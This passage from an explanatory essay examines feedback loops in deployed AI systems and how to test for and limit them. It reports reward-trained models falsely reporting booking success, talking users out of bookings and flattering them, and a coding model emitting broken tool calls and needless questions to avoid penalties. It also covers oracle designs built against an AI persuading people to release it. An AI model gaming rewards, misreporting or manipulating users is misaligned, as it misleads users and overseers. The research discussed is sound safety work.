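Attempts to prevent it had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did not help much, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Another attempt used a second model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the false reports of success, but the model being trained talked users out of booking instead, which the second model was less likely to catch.

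The researchers found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. A later experiment with different tasks partly supports the pattern. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters on the sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Problems such as false claims and populist rhetoric became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, but in the other model's posts it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. The models' approval partly carried over to people, who preferred the trained model's sales text in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons.

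But simulated users may not react as people do. In conversations that *PRISM-X* (2026) analysed, simulated users were more sycophantic than the models, which were more sycophantic than human users. People and models also influenced each other's attempts to build a personal relationship, but simulated users mostly continued as they had begun. A model trained on simulated approval could therefore learn habits that people would approve of less, or miss ones they would approve of more.

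Cursor's training avoids this problem because it uses real programmers. According to a summary on daily.dev, the model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28 percent more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. But the model also learned to avoid negative rewards by producing broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, since it couldn't be penalized for edits it didn't make.

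### Selection without intention

None of these results requires a character that wants approval. A thumbs-up can make a reply more common even if the generator produced it by chance. Suppose flattering replies get a thumbs-up 60 percent of the time and plain replies 50 percent, and each new version imitates only the approved replies. If $p_t$ is the share of flattering replies in round $t$, then

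$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = 1.2 \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

A share of 1 percent grows to about 49 percent after 25 rounds. This would take five years at five rounds a year, but just over five days at one round every five hours. Real training can change a model much more in one round, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate the actual speed.

Training is similar to the checker that chose among blind attempts at a program, except that it also changes what the generator writes next time. Kulveit's example of the popular explanation has the same structure. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* stresses that the process does not require the model to have intentions or be an agent.

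Training can attach a habit to a cue, so a model's behaviour can vary with the user without any intention behind it. The model trained by Williams and colleagues interacted with some users who rewarded encouragement and others who did not, and it scored best by treating them differently. It could learn to do this without any plan to find vulnerable people.

Williams and colleagues looked for such plans by having a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as serving the user's well-being, though it often included proposals to manipulate or deceive the user for that purpose. Explicitly harmful motives were rare. The researchers drew no firm conclusion about intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer.

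A character may still act with training in mind, and researchers have observed models choosing outputs based on the training they expected later. Such a choice is open-loop within that run, because the model predicts the training's result without seeing it. If training later reinforces the choice, that is still selection, whatever the character intended.

### What weakens the loop

Filtering is the most direct obstacle to the route through published text. If developers remove machine-written pages, the next model will not be trained on the earlier model's words. But it may still learn about their effects from pages that people wrote. If the chatbot's figure has led landlords to take 12.5 days to make repairs, a journalist's report of the delays will pass the filter.

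Other text also dilutes whatever returns. Suppose a share $s$ of the training data comes from repairs that the chatbot influenced, and the rest have an average of 10 days. Then

$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + 0.2\,s\,\theta_t,$$

and the prediction settles at $10/(1 - 0.2s)$. With $s = 0.1$ this is about 10.2 days instead of 12.5. For a subject that few people write about, $s$ may be much larger.

Differences between generations weaken the loop further. Kulveit and colleagues think that successive models must be similar enough to identify with one another for the loop to close fully. A new model with a different design or way of speaking may never produce the kind of letter that worked for its predecessor, in which case training cannot reinforce it. The old letters can still influence the new model as ordinary text, as they can influence another company's model. With a year between generations, the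 landlords may also have changed by the time the new model writes to them.

These obstacles limit training on ratings much less. Developers collect ratings on purpose and decide how much weight to give them, so other text need not dilute them. Each rating is attached to a particular reply, which makes attribution easy, and the update usually starts from the model that users rated or a closely related one. But if the tenant rates the letter as soon as it appears, the rating can only reflect what the tenant thinks of it, not how the landlord will react.

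## How to test a deployment for feedback, and how to limit it

Documentation and settings show which feedback channels a deployment is supposed to have, but feedback can also return by unplanned routes, such as when users paste text between sessions or one program passes its output to another. An experiment can find these routes. Its three stages test whether an effect of an output returns, whether anyone can attribute that effect to the output, and whether it changes what the generator writes later.

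### Testing whether an effect returns

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed a similar test for search engines. In their example, a classifier predicts which search results are news. If the search engine features those results, more people click on them, and because the classifier treats clicks as a sign of news, it rates them higher the next day. To detect this loop, Wager and colleagues add a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. The number is independent of everything else, so if the next day's prediction varies with it, there must be feedback, even if the tester doesn't know how it occurs. Comparing the two days' ratings would not reveal the loop, because ratings on consecutive days are similar even without feedback.

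Suppose raising today's prediction by 1 raises tomorrow's by $\beta$. The standard error of the estimate of $\beta$ is about

$$\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_\nu \sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the spread of tomorrow's predictions, $\sigma_\nu$ the spread of the added noise and $n$ the number of predictions. If the predictions vary four times as much as the noise, 10,000 of them give a standard error of 0.04. Halving the noise disturbs users less but requires four times as many predictions. Wager and colleagues tried the method on logs from a real search classifier, to which they had added artificial feedback, and recovered its approximate shape. The trial therefore shows that the method can measure a known loop, but not yet that it can find an unknown one in a live system.

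An assessor can test a text generator for feedback by choosing at random between two versions of an output. Suppose 2,000 tenants ask a chat assistant for a letter to their landlord. The software gives 1,000 of them a friendly letter and 1,000 a letter that sets a deadline. A classifier then predicts, from each tenant's next message, which letter the tenant received. It is trained on earlier exchanges so that it cannot memorise the ones being tested. Without feedback, the classifier should be right about half the time.

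Suppose it is right 58 percent of the time. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42 / 2000}$, or 1.1 percentage points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Let $V$ be the version and $Y$ the tenant's next message. The two versions are equally common, so $V$ has an entropy of one bit. The classifier's guess leaves at most $h(0.58)$ bits of that uncertainty, where $h(q)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $q$. Therefore

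$$I(V;Y) \ge 1 - h(0.58) = 1 + 0.58\log_2 0.58 + 0.42\log_2 0.42 \approx 0.0185,$$

which means that at least 0.018 bits return per exchange. If the true accuracy were two standard errors lower, the bound would be about 0.010 bits.

The actual amount may be larger than 0.018 bits, because the classifier can miss clues and another pair of letters might produce a bigger difference. But this figure measures how strongly the next message depends on the choice of letter, not how much the generator learns about the landlord. For example, a tenant who complains that the letter sounds rude reveals something about which version they received, even if they never sent it to the landlord.

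The chat software also resends the letter with the tenant's next message, and a classifier that could read the letter would always be right. The assessor must therefore first remove the generator's own words, including any that the tenant quotes.

### Why a null result can miss a channel

If the classifier scored exactly 50 percent on the test, its true accuracy could still be about 52 percent, which corresponds to roughly 0.001 bits per exchange. That limit applies only to these two letters, this classifier and the next message.

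The test can miss rare feedback channels. Suppose one letter in 1,000 leads to a message that identifies the version perfectly, while the rest reveal nothing. The classifier's accuracy rises from 50 percent to only 50.05 percent, and detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about four million letters. A test with 2,000 letters has a 14 percent chance of containing no informative message. The rare messages may still matter, for example if they report that a letter led to an eviction.

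A test misses slow feedback channels because their effects arrive after it ends. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* compares predictions in consecutive periods, and *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) states the method's assumption that feedback depends only on the latest prediction. This assumption fails when a conversation enters a training run six months later.

The effect may also return through a different user's search. If a newspaper reports that tenants across the city are sending letters, the report mixes the effects of both versions and may turn up in any user's search. Randomising by tenant can't detect this, but sending one version to some towns and the other to the rest might. An assessor can also put a harmless invented phrase in each version and look for it in later search results. Finding the phrase shows that the text has returned, but not how it affected readers.

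A null result should therefore come with the delay, the sample size and the places where the assessor looked.

### Attribution and change

Random assignment lets the assessor attribute a difference to the letters, but the generator may have no record of who received which. In a chat, the reply follows the letter directly, so the connection is easy to make. When news of the effects reaches the generator through search, the assessor can show it a news report and five earlier appeals and ask which one caused the reported events. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time, so a score above 26 percent over 200 trials would be hard to explain by luck.

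This trial measures what the model could do if given the right documents. In deployment, the model can't make the comparison unless the system keeps its old appeals. For feedback through training, attribution depends instead on whether the developers store each rating or outcome with the reply it concerns.

A system can be in a feedback loop even if it fails at attribution. Grok repeated its invented surname although it apparently did not recognise its own earlier posts as the source. Such a system can reinforce its past outputs, but it cannot deliberately repeat the ones that worked.

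To find out whether returned material changes later outputs, the assessor can use the same comparison as for memory, with perhaps 100 completions that include the material and 100 that do not. Removing a message also shortens the context, which can itself change the output. A second comparison therefore replaces "the landlord laughed at it" with "the landlord agreed at once" and changes nothing else. If the model's next letters are just as likely to threaten legal action in both cases, the landlord's reaction has not affected that choice.

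Feedback that has changed the weights is harder to remove. The developers could train two copies of the model, one with the conversations in question and one without, and compare their responses to the same prompts. Outsiders can only compare successive releases, which usually differ in many other ways.

### The test applied to three systems

Suppose a company uses a plain completion service to write 50,000 product descriptions overnight from a spreadsheet. No request depends on an earlier description, so the classifier should do no better than chance on that night's requests. The same service can have feedback with another customer. If a programmer dislikes a completion and rewrites the prompt, the second request depends on the first completion. The first completion isn't in the model's context, so the model can't attribute the change in the prompt to it, but the model will still write something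 different. To learn whether the supplier trains on these requests, the assessor has to read the contract and ask the supplier.

A chat assistant with memory and search needs a separate test for each delay. The tenant's next message will probably reveal something about the letter. The notes the software inserts a week later will probably reveal less, and search will reveal little unless someone has published the text. A single score for the whole system would mostly reflect the replies and could hide a weak effect through memory. To test for change, the assessor can run the later session with and without the notes, then with search results from before and after the appeal appeared.

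With a coding agent, one of the two versions can contain a deliberate error, such as a misspelled file name. The error message will almost always show which version ran, so nearly one bit returns, the maximum for two equally likely versions. The output follows the command that produced it, so the attribution is clear. Replacing a failed test result with a passing one will almost certainly change the agent's next edit. But in experiments by Lin and colleagues, running code barely improved the repair rate of strong coding systems, so a positive result at all three stages doesn't mean that feedback helps much with the final task.

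Coding agents also leave files behind. If the next session opens the same folder, it can read the previous session's code, notes and test reports even when the product has no memory feature. An assessor who wants to test the agent without memory must give each session a clean copy of the folder.

### Limiting the channels

In February 2023, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day for the Bing chatbot, where a turn is one question and one answer. Microsoft said it set the limit because very long sessions could confuse the model. It also said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. When a session reached the limit, the user had to clear the context and start a new topic. The user's first message comes before any answer, so at most four messages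 per session could carry feedback.

Microsoft soon relaxed the limits. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported an increase to six turns per session the following Tuesday, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reported that on February 24 the daily limit rose to twice its original level. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reported that by March 25 users had 200 turns per day and 20 per session, four times the original session limit of about five weeks earlier.

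Such a cap interrupts long tasks, and users can get around it by pasting the old conversation into a new session. It would also have done little to shorten the persuasive conversations in the trials described earlier, which averaged six or seven turns. It helps more against problems that build up over many turns, such as a model elaborating on its own mistakes.

Deploying the assistant without memory removes feedback between sessions, unless the user supplies it. But tenants must then explain their situation again in each session, and the assistant may recommend the same polite letter in May that failed in March.

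The supplier can exclude a model's own outputs from retrieval by keeping a record of them and dropping any web page that matches. This catches copies but misses paraphrases and newspaper reports about the text's effects. The supplier must also store outputs that it might otherwise delete for privacy. Some of the excluded pages will be useful, like many of the machine-written articles in the search experiment by Yu and colleagues.

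Filtering training data has a similar drawback. Suppose 10 percent of pages are machine-written, and a detector catches nine tenths of them but wrongly removes 5 percent of the human pages. The machine-written share falls to about 1.2 percent, but the filter also removes 4.5 human pages for every 100 pages collected. Training only on pages from before the first chatbots would avoid the problem, but the model would have no information about later events. Leaving out users' ratings and conversations blocks a more direct route for feedback, but developers then lose the error reports in those conversations.

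### Removing the incentive instead of the observation

All of these measures keep information about results away from the generator or its training. Another approach allows that information but never rewards the system during training for bringing about a result. A weather model, for example, receives new measurements every hour, but nobody trains it to change the weather. Conversely, developers could train a letter-writing model on landlords' responses and then run it without memory. Its training would have favoured letters that persuade landlords, even though it receives no information about results while in use.

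*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to remove the incentive to influence people through answers from an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the oracle tries to maximise its reward and could persuade its users to release it from its restrictions. In this design, called a counterfactual oracle, the software occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores that answer once the real outcome is known. When people do read an answer, the oracle gets no reward and its run has already ended.

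Let $F$ be the number the oracle has to predict, $o$ its answer and $E$ the event that the software hides the answer. With $I_E$ equal to 1 if $E$ happens and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

$$R = -I_E\,(F-o)^2.$$

The oracle maximises its expected reward by answering $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, its best estimate of what happens when nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers would not increase its reward, because it is rewarded only in cases without readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses causal diagrams and likewise concludes that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, because the state of that world does not affect its reward.

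Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned from cases where its prediction was hidden, and it came to predict those almost perfectly, but its error in the published cases never disappeared. A network that learned from published cases instead would eventually predict 10.5 for the company in the example, and the company would make 10.5 because people had read the prediction.

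The counterfactual answer is useful when people want a warning. If an oracle predicts that boilers will fail in January unless somebody acts, people can use the prediction to keep the boilers working. The counterfactual answer is less useful to an investor who wants to know what a company will actually earn.

The design also restricts which questions people can ask. An automatic system must be able to check the answer, so a question about a medical treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. If the software hides 1 percent of the answers, the oracle needs about 100 questions for each one it can learn from. When an answer is hidden, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle may then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

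*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the system plans using a model of a world where nobody reads its answers. People can still read every real answer, but the result depends on how well the model represents a world without readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which receives rewards for answers that people read but may choose only from a short list of safe ones. This limits what the oracle can do rather than what it can observe or gain. Combining several answers can undo the protection. If two oracles may each send five bits, together they can send any of 1,024 messages, and a combined message may be dangerous even though each half is harmless.

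### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches in a proposed system called Scientist AI. One part generates explanations for a set of observations, and another uses those explanations to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. It learns from a fixed dataset, with no feedback from the outside world. Users can also ask about an imagined world in which nobody sees the answer, without having to hide real answers from anyone.

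Scientist AI could still estimate what would happen if somebody took a given action, so Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the probability of harm is too high. They acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI itself into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and including new observations in the next question. Software built around a model can therefore use feedback even if the model alone receives none.

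*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the earlier theory more precise by requiring "consequence-invariant" training: training must not favour a version of the model because of what happens when people use it. This also rules out choosing between finished versions by their results after release. The effects of past predictions may enter the data for a later training run, but only as events for the model to explain. By the first section's test, this is still feedback, though slow, but the training does not reward the model for causing particular events.

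For example, the model could learn that announcing a long repair time makes landlords slower to do repairs. It would treat the announcement as an action and predict its effect. If several announcements would each come true once people read them, software outside the model would choose among them by written rules that people can inspect.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

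$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ limits the factor by which training can increase that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are only illustrative, because the proof supplies neither value. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because training never rewards harm directly. A real system's safety would depend on whether both arguments hold for it.

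The proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes due to missing data or computing power, agents that people build on top of the predictor, or interactions between predictors. The design also needs software that distinguishes "somebody wrote that the boiler is safe" from "the boiler is safe". The paper gives requirements for this software but no finished method.

Critics doubt that predicting and acting are so clearly separate. A commenter called raymond d argued that a sufficiently powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that collusion could defeat questions about a world without readers. A model that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody always plays the move it rates highest. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks how to cure cancer and receives a plan that includes building an agent. These objections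 show that an honest predictor can contribute to dangerous actions, but they are weaker against the narrower claim that training without rewards for outcomes makes hidden goals less likely.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI used as a guardrail could not reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. If it were as capable as the agent, there would be little reason to use the untrusted agent, except perhaps that people want systems that act, which a pure predictor does not do.

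Bengio discussed that demand in an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, saying that software could turn the predictor into an agent by having it estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He said modified training could preserve the guarantees. Such an agent could observe the results of its actions, so its safety would depend on the missing incentive and the checks on its actions. LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to develop the design, had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions, so some critics expect the design to arrive too late. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system, which would also have to cover the software around the model.

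### Restricting closed-loop AI by law

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Gordon Worley suggested a broader restriction, a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, especially AI systems that improve themselves or train other AI systems. People would then have to make any improvements themselves, which Worley argued would give them a chance to apply their own judgement each time.

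Worley listed five weaknesses himself. Two, covered in the first section, are that no system is truly open-loop and that some look open-loop only at one level. The third is that somebody can combine two open-loop systems into a closed-loop one. The fourth is that a closed-loop system might pass for open-loop until it was too late to control it. The fifth is that people will keep improving open-loop systems, which could make them dangerous. He still guessed that a moratorium might make people "20% safer", but gave no calculation for that figure.

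A regulator could not rely on testing each product separately, because products that receive no feedback on their own might receive it when combined. For example, one service might write letters and another might summarise the responses. If a third program passes the summaries to the first service, that service receives feedback on its letters. A test would have to cover the whole arrangement, including any people who carry text from one part to another.

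One commenter called the proposal a non-starter because it gains safety mainly by crippling what AI can do. Worley replied that most AI safety policies work this way, and that he was suggesting a step governments might take to make AI marginally safer, not a way to make it safe. Another commenter pointed out that factories have used neural networks in closed-loop control since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars and some heating systems use them too. Engineers limit how far and how fast these systems may adjust their settings, so a law could restrict the size of the adjustments instead of banning closed-loop control.

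The loss of capability would vary greatly between tasks. In the experiments described earlier, it was small for repairing code and large for controlling a robot arm. The risk Worley had in mind also varies, since a robot arm that corrects its grip poses much less of it than a system that trains its own successor. A rule aimed at systems that change their own weights or train other models would address his main concern without restricting most ordinary uses of feedback.
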